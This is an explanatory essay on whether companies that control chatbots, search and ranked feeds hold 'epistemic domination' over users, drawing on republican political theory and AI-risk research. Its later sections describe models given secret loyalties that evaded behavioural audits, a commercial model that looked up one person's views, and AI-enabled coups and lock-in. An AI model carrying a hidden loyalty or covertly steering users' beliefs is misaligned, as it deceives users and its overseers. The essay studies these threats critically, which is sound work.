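# Epistemic Domination Through Control of Cognitive Infrastructure

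## What cognitive infrastructure is and who controls it

Cognitive infrastructure refers to the systems that many people rely on to find, interpret and weigh information, such as search engines, ranked social media feeds and chatbots built on large language models. A small number of companies run the most popular of these systems. Those companies, and any government able to compel them, have privileged access, meaning they can alter or inspect the systems in ways that users cannot. Philosophers and researchers in AI governance disagree about whether this access amounts to epistemic domination, a standing, one-sided power to control what evidence other people see. They also disagree about whether people lose anything by living under such a power while it goes unused. The dispute is partly about values, but much of it depends on how the systems work and who controls them.

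*How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI in education, uses "infrastructure" for systems that people widely depend on, that they have built into their practices over a long time, and that shape what they can do and judge. A system's popularity alone doesn't make it infrastructure. A chatbot that a student consults every evening to check whether she has understood photosynthesis would qualify. The paper's concern is that a chatbot's mistakes are harder to correct than a teacher's. A pupil who disputes a teacher's assessment can go to another teacher or to the textbook, and the teacher has to answer for mistakes. According to the paper, the chatbot has no such arrangement around it. This slightly overstates the difference, since the student can also check a chatbot against the textbook, but she can't get the error fixed for the next student.

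In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) object to calling AI "infrastructure". They argue that when lawmakers treat AI as enabling infrastructure, like electricity, they regulate particular uses after the important design choices have been made, and so fail to address the power that has accumulated upstream. They propose classing some advanced systems as a fourth social actor beside people, states and enterprises. Their criticism of regulation seems fair, but the proposed label draws attention to the system and away from the enterprise that can rewrite it overnight.

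### How many people rely on it

ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, is the largest chatbot. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from 29 September, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. By December, more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Both figures are the company's own counts. They measure reach much better than reliance, since a weekly user may have asked only one question.

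Survey data come closer to measuring reliance. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026 by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It found that 49% of adults use chatbots, and about a quarter do so daily. Of all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news. Sixty percent read the AI-written summaries that now appear above search results, and another 10% were unsure whether they do. At least one adult in ten therefore reads these summaries without using a chatbot.

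The same survey also shows the limits of chatbots' reach. Half of American adults never use a chatbot, and roughly seven in ten of those think it unlikely that they will start within a year. The 13% share for news is modest. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over.

Chatbot use is concentrated in a few products. Pew found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 14% Meta AI, while each of the other chatbots it asked about was below 10%. The gap looks wider when measured by traffic. When it counted 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app.

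### One question through a chatbot

Suppose a voter types, "Measure C would cap yearly rent increases at 3 percent. What would it do, and should I vote for it?" At least six layers of cognitive infrastructure affect the reply.

The deepest part of this infrastructure is the training data. A developer gathers an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts that text well. The parameters come to store a great deal of information about the world, which *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls parametric knowledge. For the voter's question, the relevant data is whatever economists, editorial writers and tenants' forums had written about rent control before the developer stopped collecting text. Measure C itself is probably too recent to be included. If the writing on rent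 control leans one way, the reply may have the same slant, called a latent bias, although nobody asked for it.

The developer then adjusts how the trained model behaves, a stage called post-training. Staff or contractors write example answers, people or other AI systems score the model's drafts, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This stage largely determines whether a model asked "should I vote for it?" gives a recommendation, politely refuses, or lists arguments on both sides. It also determines what counts as a balanced list.

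The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator places before the user's first message. The operator may be the developer or another organisation that rents the model. One operator might write that replies about ballot measures should follow the official voter guide and make no recommendation. A landlords' association could run a chatbot on the same model and instruct it to mention a measure's effect on new construction first. A new prompt applies to every conversation from the moment the operator saves it, as users of the chatbot Grok discovered when its maker, xAI, changed its instructions in 2025.

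Because Measure C is new, the chatbot will probably search the web. Software sends a query to a search index, retrieves some pages and adds extracts to the text the model processes. The company chooses the index, the ranking rule, the publishers it licenses content from and the sites it blocks. Campaigns and newspapers also have some influence, since they write the pages. AI may have generated some of those pages. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of published US news articles are wholly or partly AI-generated.

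The memory layer makes a chatbot answer two people differently. If the chatbot has stored that the voter rents and worries about money, its reply may open with what tenants would save. A landlord asking the same question may read first about maintenance costs. Each reply could be accurate, and neither person would see the other's. The amount of stored information is also growing. Mediasat reported that OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that run without prompting, monitor connected email and calendars and flag changes the user may have missed. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research and so for one of the infrastructure's owners, expect later systems to recall a user's history over long periods and perhaps anticipate needs before the user states them.

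The last part is the interface defaults, which determine which model replies, whether web search is on, what follow-up questions appear under the answer, and where advertisements go. At the September event, OpenAI showed ChatGPT finding plugins (small add-on services) during a conversation. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) compared this to sponsored sites on Google. In ChatGPT's Enterprise workspaces, dots are on by default.

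The times and costs below are rough orders of magnitude for a leading commercial chatbot.

| Layer | Who can change it | Time and cost | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer; faintly, anyone who publishes text online | Months; tens of millions of dollars or more | At most a general description |
| Post-training | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone with a copy | Days to months; from hundreds of dollars for a narrow change to millions for a full round | Published guidelines, where they exist, but not the scores or examples |
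| System prompt | The developer or operator | Minutes; almost nothing | Usually nothing, unless the operator publishes it |
| Retrieved sources | The developer or operator; indirectly, publishers and campaigns | Hours to days; little for the owner | The links in the reply, but not the pages left out |
| Memory | The developer; partly the user | Immediate; almost nothing | Often the stored notes, but not their effect on a reply |
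| Interface defaults | The developer or operator; the user, within the settings on offer | Days; some engineering time | The settings, if the user looks for them |

The system prompt is about the easiest thing to change and among the hardest for a user to see, while retrieved sources at least leave links behind. The table also qualifies Li and colleagues' claim that nobody can technically correct a model at the level of a specific judgement, so society has to wait for companies to retrain it. That is close to true for an outside teacher who has found a mistake. It is much less true for the company, which can add a sentence to the prompt, block a source or run a narrow round of post-training the same week, though the fix may not hold for every phrasing of the question.

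### The same question in a ranked feed

A feed doesn't write an answer. It chooses among things other people have written, usually in two steps. Software first collects a few hundred or thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. A model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, and a formula turns the estimates into a score:

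score = (w₁ × probability of a like) + (w₂ × probability of a reply) + …

The company sets the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. The voter might have a 10% chance of liking a furious post about Measure C and a 1% chance of replying to it, compared with 20% and 0.2% for an explainer from the elections office. On those two terms alone, the furious post would score 0.185 and the explainer 0.127, so the furious post would rank higher. If the company cut the reply weight to 1, the scores would be 0.06 and 0.102, and the explainer would rank higher for this voter and everyone in a similar position.

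An engineer can make that change in minutes, although companies normally test such changes on a fraction of users first. Retraining the model that estimates the probabilities takes longer and costs more. Outsiders can affect the ranking by writing posts that provoke replies. Users can see who wrote each post, which they can't do when a chatbot blends its sources, and they can often switch to a chronological view. They don't see the scores or the posts ranked too low to reach.

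### Altering, inspecting and holding data

Privileged access covers three different abilities. Altering a system means changing any of the layers or weights just described.

Inspecting a model means seeing the parameters, prompt, unreleased versions and internal test results that users cannot see. A voter who asks about Measure C gets one reply, but a developer can ask the same question ten thousand times, with and without a new line in the prompt, and count how the replies shift. Inspection has limits even for owners. As Li and colleagues observe, the assumptions behind a model's judgements are spread across parameters that don't correspond to any concept an expert could identify and dispute, so a developer finds out what a change did mainly by testing.

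Holding data about users is a separate matter. The holder can use conversation logs, stored memories, connected mailboxes and click records to learn what particular people believe, what they worry about, and how they responded last time.

Not everyone with one of these abilities has the others. A newspaper that builds a chatbot on a rented model writes the prompt and may keep its readers' questions, but it cannot examine the parameters. An auditor may be able to inspect a model without being able to change it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, can inspect and alter that copy but has no control over the copies other people use. The company behind a consumer chatbot typically has all of these abilities, and the combination matters more than any one of them because it lets the company make a change, measure how different groups of users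 respond, and adjust. Li and colleagues add that consulting outside experts doesn't alter this arrangement, because the firm still makes the final decision. Governments mostly get their access indirectly, through law, contracts or ownership.

### Belief, preference and autonomy

A belief is something a person takes to be true, and a preference is wanting one thing more than another. A voter may believe that a rent cap slows new building and also prefer protecting present tenants to making room for newcomers. A chatbot that corrects a false belief about building can change her vote without changing her preference. Preference shaping would instead change how much she cares about tenants relative to newcomers. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because the changed vote looks the same from outside.

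In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by how each works. Persuasion means openly offering reasons, while coercion means removing the acceptable alternatives, as when an employer threatens to dismiss staff who vote for Measure C. In both cases the target knows what is happening and still makes the decision herself. They define manipulation as intentional influence that stays hidden and exploits weak points in how a person decides.

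This definition is somewhat hard to apply to chatbots. A secret prompt might restrict a chatbot's reply to true arguments against Measure C. The voter can see every argument in the reply, but not how they were selected. This seems to be manipulation, because it exploits the voter's assumption that the list is complete, but someone could reasonably call it one-sided persuasion. A latent bias with exactly the same effect falls outside the definition because nobody intends it.

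Manipulation is usually thought to damage autonomy, or self-government. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed the view that a person is autonomous when she can step back from her motives, consider them and endorse them as her own. But whoever planted a motive may also have shaped the standards by which she judges it. John Christman amended the view by adding a historical test, which is whether she would have resisted the process that gave her the motive if she had attended to it. For the secret prompt, the test is what the voter would think if someone showed her the prompt.

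Epistemic autonomy applies the same idea to forming beliefs. Nobody has time to master every subject, so it has to allow for relying on what others report. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* (2026), Daniel Bracker and René van Woudenberg of VU Amsterdam list four features that a person can have to a greater or lesser degree: figuring things out herself, trusting others for good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing her own cognitive abilities, and believing conscientiously. Their example is Agnes, who uses the writing assistant Grammarly. She has minimal autonomy in using it at nine years old, but a high degree as a professional editor, because she can then judge its suggestions. They also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which a person goes on feeling competent while growing dependent.

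On this account, the same system can enlarge one person's autonomy and shrink another's, depending in large part on the user's skill and on whether their trust matches the system's reliability. Privileged access directly affects that match. An editor who has learned over a year where the software goes wrong has good reason to rely on it elsewhere. If the company then retunes it without telling anyone, she is as skilled as before, but what she learned about the old version may no longer tell her when to trust the new one.

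## The view that the power to steer is itself a loss of freedom

Republican political philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic and not the American party, hold that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over her choices. They call this ideal non-domination. Suppose the company that runs the voter's chatbot goes for years without slanting an answer about Measure C or anything else, and nobody there wants to. Most people would probably say that its users have lost nothing, but on the republican view the company's power to slant answers can still make them less free.

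### The kindly master

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit arrives at this ideal by criticizing two older accounts of freedom. Thomas Hobbes thought that people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want to do. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner who longs to leave could then become free by learning to enjoy prison life. Pettit calls this objection devastating, because Hobbes's account would let people escape any unfreedom by giving up on whatever they can't have. Berlin instead counted obstacles to every option as limits on freedom, including options the person has no wish to take.

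Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves all the doors open but can shut any of them whenever he likes, so she can go where she wants only as long as he lets her. Pettit calls this standby control. The Romans had a harsher example, the slave with a kindly master. The slave may spend his days as he pleases and never receive an order he dislikes, but everything he does depends on his master's continuing goodwill. Pettit thinks the same is true of a wife whose husband has legal powers that she lacks, and of a worker whose employer can dismiss him at will, even if the husband or employer would rather not have the power.

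Berlin's point about the prisoner also applies to a slave. A slave who trains himself to want only what his master allows will never be stopped from doing what he wants. He is still unfree, however content he is and however kind his master, because the master decides what he may do.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who define freedom by what other people prevent, dispute this conclusion. They think an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it, so a tiny likelihood means a tiny loss. A republican will reply that it matters why the likelihood is tiny. A slave protected only by his master's temperament still depends on the master, whereas a law against interference would give him something else to rely on. Much of the disagreement about AI companies reflects this difference, because someone who trusts a company's character and expects it to last will see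 little to fear in powers it doesn't use.

### An assistant that gives fair answers

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies a three-part formula from Pettit's earlier work to algorithms. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make.

Pettit recognises three kinds of interference: removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and misrepresenting it. The chatbot company can't take "no" off the ballot or fine the voter for choosing it, but it could misrepresent the measure. If Measure C exempted new buildings, for instance, a reply that left this out would mislead her about what she was voting on. The company could do this more or less at will by adding a line to the system prompt.

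Impunity is harder to establish. A company that would face a lawsuit, a leak by an employee or a loss of customers can't slant its answers with complete impunity. Pettit allows for this by treating domination as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how difficult and dangerous it is to interfere, on whether the power lasts or comes from a moment's luck, like a mugger's, and even on how comfortable the powerful party would feel about using it. A chatbot company's power over its users is lasting and easy to use. The danger to the company of using it depends on the law, on rivals and on the chance of getting caught.

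So when the honest company's chatbot gives the voter a fair answer, she gets it only because the company allows it. Her beliefs about Measure C may be true and well supported, but any assurance she has that the next answer will be fair depends on the company's good intentions.

The formula excludes two kinds of influence. The first is influence on terms the user has set, as when she tells the chatbot to argue against whatever she believes. Hamilton quotes a parallel from Pettit, the alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking up the drink. The second is latent bias, because the formula covers only more or less intentional acts. Privileged access blurs this second exception, though, because once the company's own tests have revealed the bias, leaving it in place is a decision the company has made without its users.

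The argument about adapting preferences is slightly different here, because Berlin's prisoner had to change his own wishes, while the owner of an assistant might be able to change its users' wishes for them through preference shaping. After a year of conversations, the voter might care less about newcomers to her city. She would find the chatbot's answers agreeable and report no interference, so high user satisfaction is poor evidence that users are free.

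A slave usually has to please even a kind master, which gives the example much of its force. Hamilton thinks something similar happens online, and describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that adverts don't give away the surprise. But the system really would send those adverts, so he is avoiding ordinary interference rather than guarding against a power that isn't being used. Few people also try to please OpenAI before asking ChatGPT about a subject like rent control.

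Pettit's answer would have to come from his eyeball test, on which free people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on whether people have such a reason, even if they don't feel afraid. Someone too bold to fear her master still has good reason to, and so, presumably, does someone who has never thought about him. A newspaper that depends on a chatbot's links for its readers might feel the power of the company running the chatbot more sharply than those readers do. The comparison with slavery is still strained, because a master controls a slave's body and whole day, while the company could at most mislead its users about the things they ask.

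### Two definitions of epistemic domination

Writers who apply the idea to evidence have defined it in two ways. In *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Keith Raymond Harris says that epistemic domination occurs when one party can control the evidence available to another, who can't do the same in return. It comes in degrees, exists even if the control is never used, and can be benign, as it usually is with teachers.

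The stronger version adds the republican condition that the people affected can't check the power. One of its most explicit statements is a draft paper by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In 2026 the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked the model for a political theory paper that a leading journal might publish, and he printed the result in Persuasion's *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated*. The draft defines epistemic domination as an actor's capacity to arbitrarily shape the conditions under which a political community forms its beliefs, preferences and judgements. Editors and teachers shape those conditions too, but professional norms, competitors and the institutions they answer to constrain them. The draft argues that nothing adequately constrains AI companies.

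Claude suggested five topics, including this one. Mounk gave one round of broad comments on each section and spent under two hours on the paper, including reading it. He looked up only a few of the references, and no journal reviewed it. He was testing whether AI can write publishable political theory, not defending the thesis. The draft therefore has no scholarly authority, and its quotations from Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill need checking before anyone relies on them.

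Some steps in the draft's argument are weak. It relies on Tocqueville's fear that majority opinion limits what people think, but its definition requires an actor who could impose such limits deliberately, and by its own account nobody sets out to impose the ones Tocqueville describes. It also claims that Pettit deals with limits on people's choices and so misses power over how they understand those choices. His category of misrepresentation covers a good part of that power, though perhaps not power over which questions occur to people. The draft's introduction names Google, Meta and OpenAI as examples but omits Anthropic, whose position is much the same.

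The table applies both definitions to five cases.

| Who controls the evidence | Harris's definition | Checks on the power | Republican version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent of a young child | Yes, strongly, but less as the child grows up | Relatives, schools and child-protection law, but not the child | Outside its scope |
| Newspaper | Yes, weakly where readers have other sources | Professional norms, libel law, other papers | No, unless it is the only source and answers to nobody |
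| Scientist | Yes, within the specialism | Other researchers, journals, published data | Usually no |
| Censoring state | Yes, strongly | Very few | Yes |
| Chatbot owner | Yes, more so for people who consult little else | In dispute | Depends on the checks |

The two definitions disagree most clearly about scientists. A climate researcher controls evidence that few members of the public could gather or even read, so on Harris's definition she dominates them in that area. On the republican definition she usually doesn't, because other groups keep their own temperature records and can check her work on the public's behalf and expose her. Both definitions count it as domination when nobody else can check, as when a drug company withholds unfavourable trial results.

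Parental power is a hard case for the republican version. A four-year-old can't contest what her parents let her see, so their power over her seems to be the unchecked kind that republicans call domination. Pettit largely limits his account of a free society to adults. This avoids the conclusion that parents dominate their children, but it doesn't identify any check on parents' power.

Even a state that censors has less control than it would like. Harris points out that citizens use virtual private networks to reach blocked websites, and that heavy censorship is easy to notice and prompts people to look for what is missing. Some governments therefore settle for making unwelcome material inconvenient to find. A chatbot's owner wouldn't have quite the same problem, because a reply that omits something looks much like any other.

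By Harris's definition, the chatbot's owner clearly dominates its users epistemically, because the company can change what evidence they see and they have no comparable control over what it sees. But little follows from this, because something similar is true of librarians. Domination in the republican sense is a serious accusation, and supporting it requires evidence about institutions, specifically whether users, courts, journalists or auditors can discover a slant and make the company remove it. Two people could agree on all of those facts and still disagree about whether AI companies "epistemically dominate" their users, because they define the term differently.

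### Citizens, companies and structures

Republican theorists usually distinguish private domination, by a husband or an employer, from public domination, by the state. In *Digital Domination*, Aytac (2022) thinks that social media companies fit neither description. He proposes to classify domination by the choices it threatens rather than by who holds the power. A private company that can interfere with what people do as citizens has what he calls quasi-public domination over them.

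The argument relies on Pettit's theory of democracy, which holds that elections alone can't keep a government under control. Citizens also have to notice bad decisions, object to them and get a proper hearing, so that officials learn which policies they can't defend in public. This requires a place for public debate. Aytac argues that social media companies can interfere with that debate by removing political speech under rules that they largely write and enforce themselves. They can also change which posts people see, and he thinks that ranking posts for engagement pushes people towards the like-minded, which makes reasoned argument with opponents rarer. If companies can weaken citizens' control over the government, those citizens become more vulnerable to the government as well as to the companies. Aytac compares corporate lobbying to persuading a slave's master to treat the slave differently,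 and direct control over political speech to becoming a second master.

The claim about like-minded exposure is the weaker one, because some researchers doubt that "filter bubbles" exist. A company can dominate its users through a power it doesn't use, but not through one it doesn't have, so a company that couldn't polarise its users if it tried doesn't dominate them in that respect. The power to delete posts isn't in doubt, but that part of the argument applies poorly to chatbots, which mostly don't host public debate, although a chatbot may be where a citizen first learns that there is something to object to.

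All of this assumes that the dominator has a will. Hamilton discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have none, and that replacing a moody official with a fixed rule could therefore reduce domination. They accept that it does so only if the people behind the rule are accountable to those it affects, so the owner's power still matters.

Radical republicans think that looking for an owner misses part of the problem. Frank Lovett, who defends the usual view, imagines an island whose slave masters repent and sail away, and concludes that the domination ends when they leave. Alex Gourevitch, a radical, counts as masters of Roman slaves both their particular owners and everyone who upheld slavery. In the same way, a worker with no property can leave any one employer but has to work for somebody. Michael Thompson adds that the people at the top of such an arrangement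 can shape what everyone else regards as normal. Radicals argue that users of digital platforms get into habits and come to treat constant tracking and ranking as ordinary, while advertising income pushes any company in that position to behave in much the same way. On this view, asking users for consent, or helping them move to a rival, would change which company has the power but leave the arrangement in place.

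Pettit takes a middle position, saying that poverty, prejudice or bargaining advantages can dominate people in a secondary sense by more or less guaranteeing that some person or company will be able to dominate them. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, finds both elements in AI systems used in fields such as healthcare. Developers make the important decisions, the opacity of the systems leaves gaps in accountability, and wider social structures make it hard for the people affected to object. This combination seems to fit chatbots. If OpenAI's executives quit tomorrow, hundreds of millions of people would still rely on ChatGPT, and somebody else would soon be able to alter it. But somebody must still choose a direction for the result to be steering rather than drift.

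### Whether weak influence dominates anyone

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2022) doubt that individuals have much to complain about when AI is used to analyse their data and target them with adverts, recommendations and other attempts to shape their behaviour. They frame their argument in terms of privacy, exploitation and manipulation rather than domination, but it bears directly on domination too.

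Benn and Lazar review evidence that a targeted message has only a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour, and that people are harder to sway when more is at stake. Political adverts might be more effective, but one vote almost never decides an election, so even a voter swayed by an advert suffers little as a result. They also think that attempted manipulation is less disrespectful when it will probably fail. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, forthcoming in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, is sceptical in some of the same ways, and rejects the claim that automated influence moves users in ways they have little or no control over.

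Benn and Lazar take the effects on groups much more seriously, and call them stochastic manipulation. If 200,000 people vote on Measure C and a slanted chatbot switches one in 200 of them from yes to no, the average voter had only a 0.5% chance of being switched, but the 1,000 switched votes move the margin by 2,000. In a close vote, a few people at the company would have decided the outcome. Benn and Lazar object that nobody gave those people the authority to do so, a complaint that belongs to the whole political community more than to any one voter.

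Defenders of the republican view can point out that these estimates come from advertising, search and feeds. The journal accepted the article in June 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the article can't settle how much a chatbot can sway its user.

They can also cite Benn and Lazar's view of surveillance, that people lack sovereignty over their own lives if somebody is able to observe them without adequate limits, whether or not anybody looks. This is very close to the argument about the kindly master. If an unused power to watch can wrong an individual, an unused power to steer might do so too. Benn and Lazar could answer with their footnote on "able", which says roughly that someone is able to do something if they would be likely enough to succeed if they tried. In this sense a company is able to read a user's messages, because it will succeed if it tries, but a company that can switch one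 voter in 200 isn't able to switch any particular voter.

So it matters what the company has to succeed at. If it has to change her vote, Benn and Lazar are right about cases like this one. For Pettit, though, the company has interfered if it misleads her about the measure, even if she would have voted the same way. Misleading her is much easier than changing her vote, especially if the measure is obscure and she has read about it nowhere else. Harris's definition is even easier to meet, because the company controls her evidence whether or not she believes it. He adds that a lot of misleading evidence can weaken someone's justification for a true belief even if she keeps believing it.

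*Non-domination as a barely fulfillable aspiration under surveillance capitalism* (Helder, 2026), a master's thesis written in reply to Benn and Lazar, makes a similar argument. It concedes that direct manipulation hasn't been proved to dominate individuals, and relies instead on companies' control over the information people come across. That control most affects someone who learns about the measure only from one chatbot, and has very little effect on someone who reads widely and asks the chatbot an occasional question.

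### Whether experts dominate everyone else

The voter can't run her own study of rent control, and most of what she knows about it comes from people who were better placed to find out. If depending on evidence that others control made her unfree, then economists, doctors and librarians would all dominate her, and the concept of domination would be too broad to be useful for criticising AI companies.

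Harris can accept that experts dominate the public, because he uses "epistemic domination" to describe an imbalance without condemning it. He thinks some degree of epistemic domination is almost inevitable, but he warns that concern about it can easily turn into paranoia. Some people who reject climate science, for example, picture scientists as a single body that manipulates data for its own ends. He suggests making science more transparent and drawing attention to how scientists' interests diverge.

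Republicans can say that the objection confuses two reasons for deferring to someone. Pettit's eyeball test excludes only deference that comes from an imbalance in the power to interfere. A patient who takes her doctor's advice because the doctor knows more isn't deferring for that reason. Her deference would be closer to the kind Pettit's test excludes if the doctor could falsify her lab results and no colleague, court or second laboratory could ever find out.

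I think this answers the charge about expertise, but it leaves a difficulty about checks.

Patients can't check their doctors' work and voters can't inspect a model's parameters, so both rely on somebody else to do it. Pettit's standard is that safeguards should leave people with no good reason for fear or deference. This standard is clear enough when applied to a slave, but vague when applied to a chatbot user. One republican could say that laws and audits would meet it, while another could argue that users need a direct say in how the company runs the system.

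On either reading, the company can keep its power to alter the chatbot. The access that would let it slant an answer about Measure C also lets it correct a wrong one, and a chatbot that nobody could alter would go on repeating its mistakes. Republicans ask only that somebody besides the company control how it uses that access. Giving this control to a government is risky because, as Pettit warns, a state with enough power to protect people from private domination probably has enough to dominate them itself. Benn and Lazar go further and say that giving national governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even less attractive than leaving it with the technology companies.

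## The view that a few actors could use AI influence to gain or keep power

Republican theorists object to a company's power over what people believe even if the company never uses it. Some researchers of catastrophic AI risk worry more concretely that someone will use such power to take or keep control of a country, and that elections, courts and protests won't be able to undo the result. Different writers defend different parts of this argument, which has five premises when put together.

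1. AI systems become better than people at persuading people. The test is how far conversations with AI change minds, and for how long.
2. A few companies or governments supply the systems that most people use. The test is whether competition and choice protect users, since people who can easily leave a slanted system are harder to control.
3. Suppliers can steer these systems without getting caught. This depends on how precisely an owner can control a model, whether outsiders can tell, and whether users notice that something is influencing them.
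4. Voters, officials and the suppliers' own staff, who would normally stop an abuse of power, fail to do so because the systems have influenced them. This depends on how strong and how noticeable the influence is, and on whether laws, audits and warnings from employees still work.
5. The result becomes hard to reverse. No experiment can test this directly, so the evidence has to come from past regimes and from how well legal safeguards hold up.

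The claim about persuasion has the best experimental support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, although most of the effect on people's attitudes wore off within months. There is also good evidence that AI has few suppliers. ChatGPT has a large lead among consumers, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, the paid connections that let a company build a model into its own products. Officials and office staff may therefore depend on the same few suppliers as voters.

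### Users and suppliers

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. In one, influence goes to whoever can deploy the best systems, most likely the corporations, campaigns and states that already spend heavily on persuasion. In the other, it goes to the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppliers would have this influence even if all their customers had the same access.

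Suppose the campaigns for and against Measure C pay the same price to use the same model, and each uses it to talk to 50,000 people who would otherwise stay at home on election day. If the model wins over 4% of the people it talks to for each campaign, both gain 2,000 votes and the gains cancel out. Now suppose the supplier has trained the model to argue slightly less well against rent caps, so that it wins over only 2% for the "no" side. The "yes" side comes out 1,000 votes ahead, although both campaigns had equal access to the model.

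If a chatbot refused to argue against the measure, the "no" campaign would notice and could switch to another supplier. Weaker arguments would be much harder to spot, because the campaign would need to compare its chatbot's work with its opponent's. Suppliers can't avoid deciding what their models will argue for, since most people would probably want a model to refuse to argue for some things, such as persecuting a minority.

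Hackenburg and colleagues also think persuasive AI could spread power more widely. If the AI became cheap, a small charity could compete with a well-funded rival, and if the claims were accurate, the people it talked to might end up better informed. Cheap access would reduce the advantage of rich users, but it would not limit the suppliers' power. It might even increase that power, since the charity and its rival would then both depend on which arguments the same model would produce.

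Some of the obstacles they describe also affect campaigns that use AI more than the companies that supply it. A campaign has to get past platforms' account checks and blocks on automated messages, then hold people's attention. In the experiments, the typical conversation on political attitudes lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time to expect from someone who isn't paid to take part. The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience that comes back every week with its own questions.

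Equal access among customers also doesn't cover the systems a supplier keeps for itself. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that build them, where a few employees may have access to models that are more capable than anything on sale, possibly with fewer restrictions. They worry that a company could use these models to build up economic and political power before anyone outside notices. They acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use their unreleased systems, so their argument is mainly that companies have the opportunity to do this.

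### AI-enabled seizures of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that nobody has ever been able to seize a country alone. Anyone who tries needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running, and some attempts have failed because they refused. If AI systems could do most of the work of these soldiers and officials, a small group would need far fewer people to cooperate.

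Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers. A leader might build a workforce of AI systems that obey him rather than the law. Someone might give widely used systems a hidden loyalty to himself, or a small group might have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which could help with strategy, weapons, hacking and persuasion. The person responsible could be a head of state or the head of an AI company.

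Hidden loyalties are the most closely connected to cognitive infrastructure. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if what it writes or does advances a particular actor's interests and nobody has told its operators, auditors or users about the loyalty. The actor might be a foreign government or an executive at the company that made the model.

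*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the research organisation Forethought, explains that secret loyalties vary in how often they affect the model and in how much the model decides for itself. A narrow loyalty might make a chatbot leave out an exemption for new buildings whenever someone asks about Measure C, and have no effect otherwise. A model with a broad loyalty would consider in every conversation whether it could help its principal, the actor it is loyal to, and decide how. A broad loyalty would be more useful for gaining power, because nobody can foresee every situation that will matter. But the model would act on it more often, giving investigators more evidence to find.

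Researchers have already built simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and audits that could examine only the models' outward behaviour did not detect them. Kwon and colleagues also mention a leading commercial model that regularly looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour is worrying, but people did discover it, and it doesn't prove that anyone created it on purpose, as a secret loyalty in Forethought's sense requires.

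### How much work persuasion has to do

Someone could gain power mainly through persuasion, or use persuasion to support another method, such as force or wealth. If persuasion were the main method, it would have to change many people's minds about things they care about. The change would have to last until they voted, unless the supplier could keep renewing it. Opponents would also be trying to persuade the same people, perhaps with equally good systems.

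Much weaker influence could help someone who already had other kinds of power. For example, a president who controls the security forces might decide to ignore a court ruling and postpone an election. She might succeed without public approval if, for a fortnight, people couldn't agree on whether the ruling was valid, officials who asked a chatbot about their legal duties got answers that favoured waiting, and officials who refused to cooperate couldn't easily find out how many others had refused. The effect wouldn't need to last until the following year.

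Evidence that AI persuasion fades or changes few votes therefore counts much more against the claim that it could win power than against the claim that it could help a coup succeed. But the president in this example relies mostly on the security forces and might succeed without any control over chatbots. *AI-Enabled Coups* treats persuasion as one useful capability among several, so it supports the claim that steering people's beliefs could make a coup easier much more than the claim that steering beliefs could cause a catastrophe by itself.

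### Lock-in

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes catastrophic risks from existential ones by whether humanity could recover. It describes catastrophes as events that can harm roughly a tenth of the world's population or more, but from which people eventually rebuild. Existential risks include human extinction and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Lock-in is the process by which the beliefs or values of one period become permanent.

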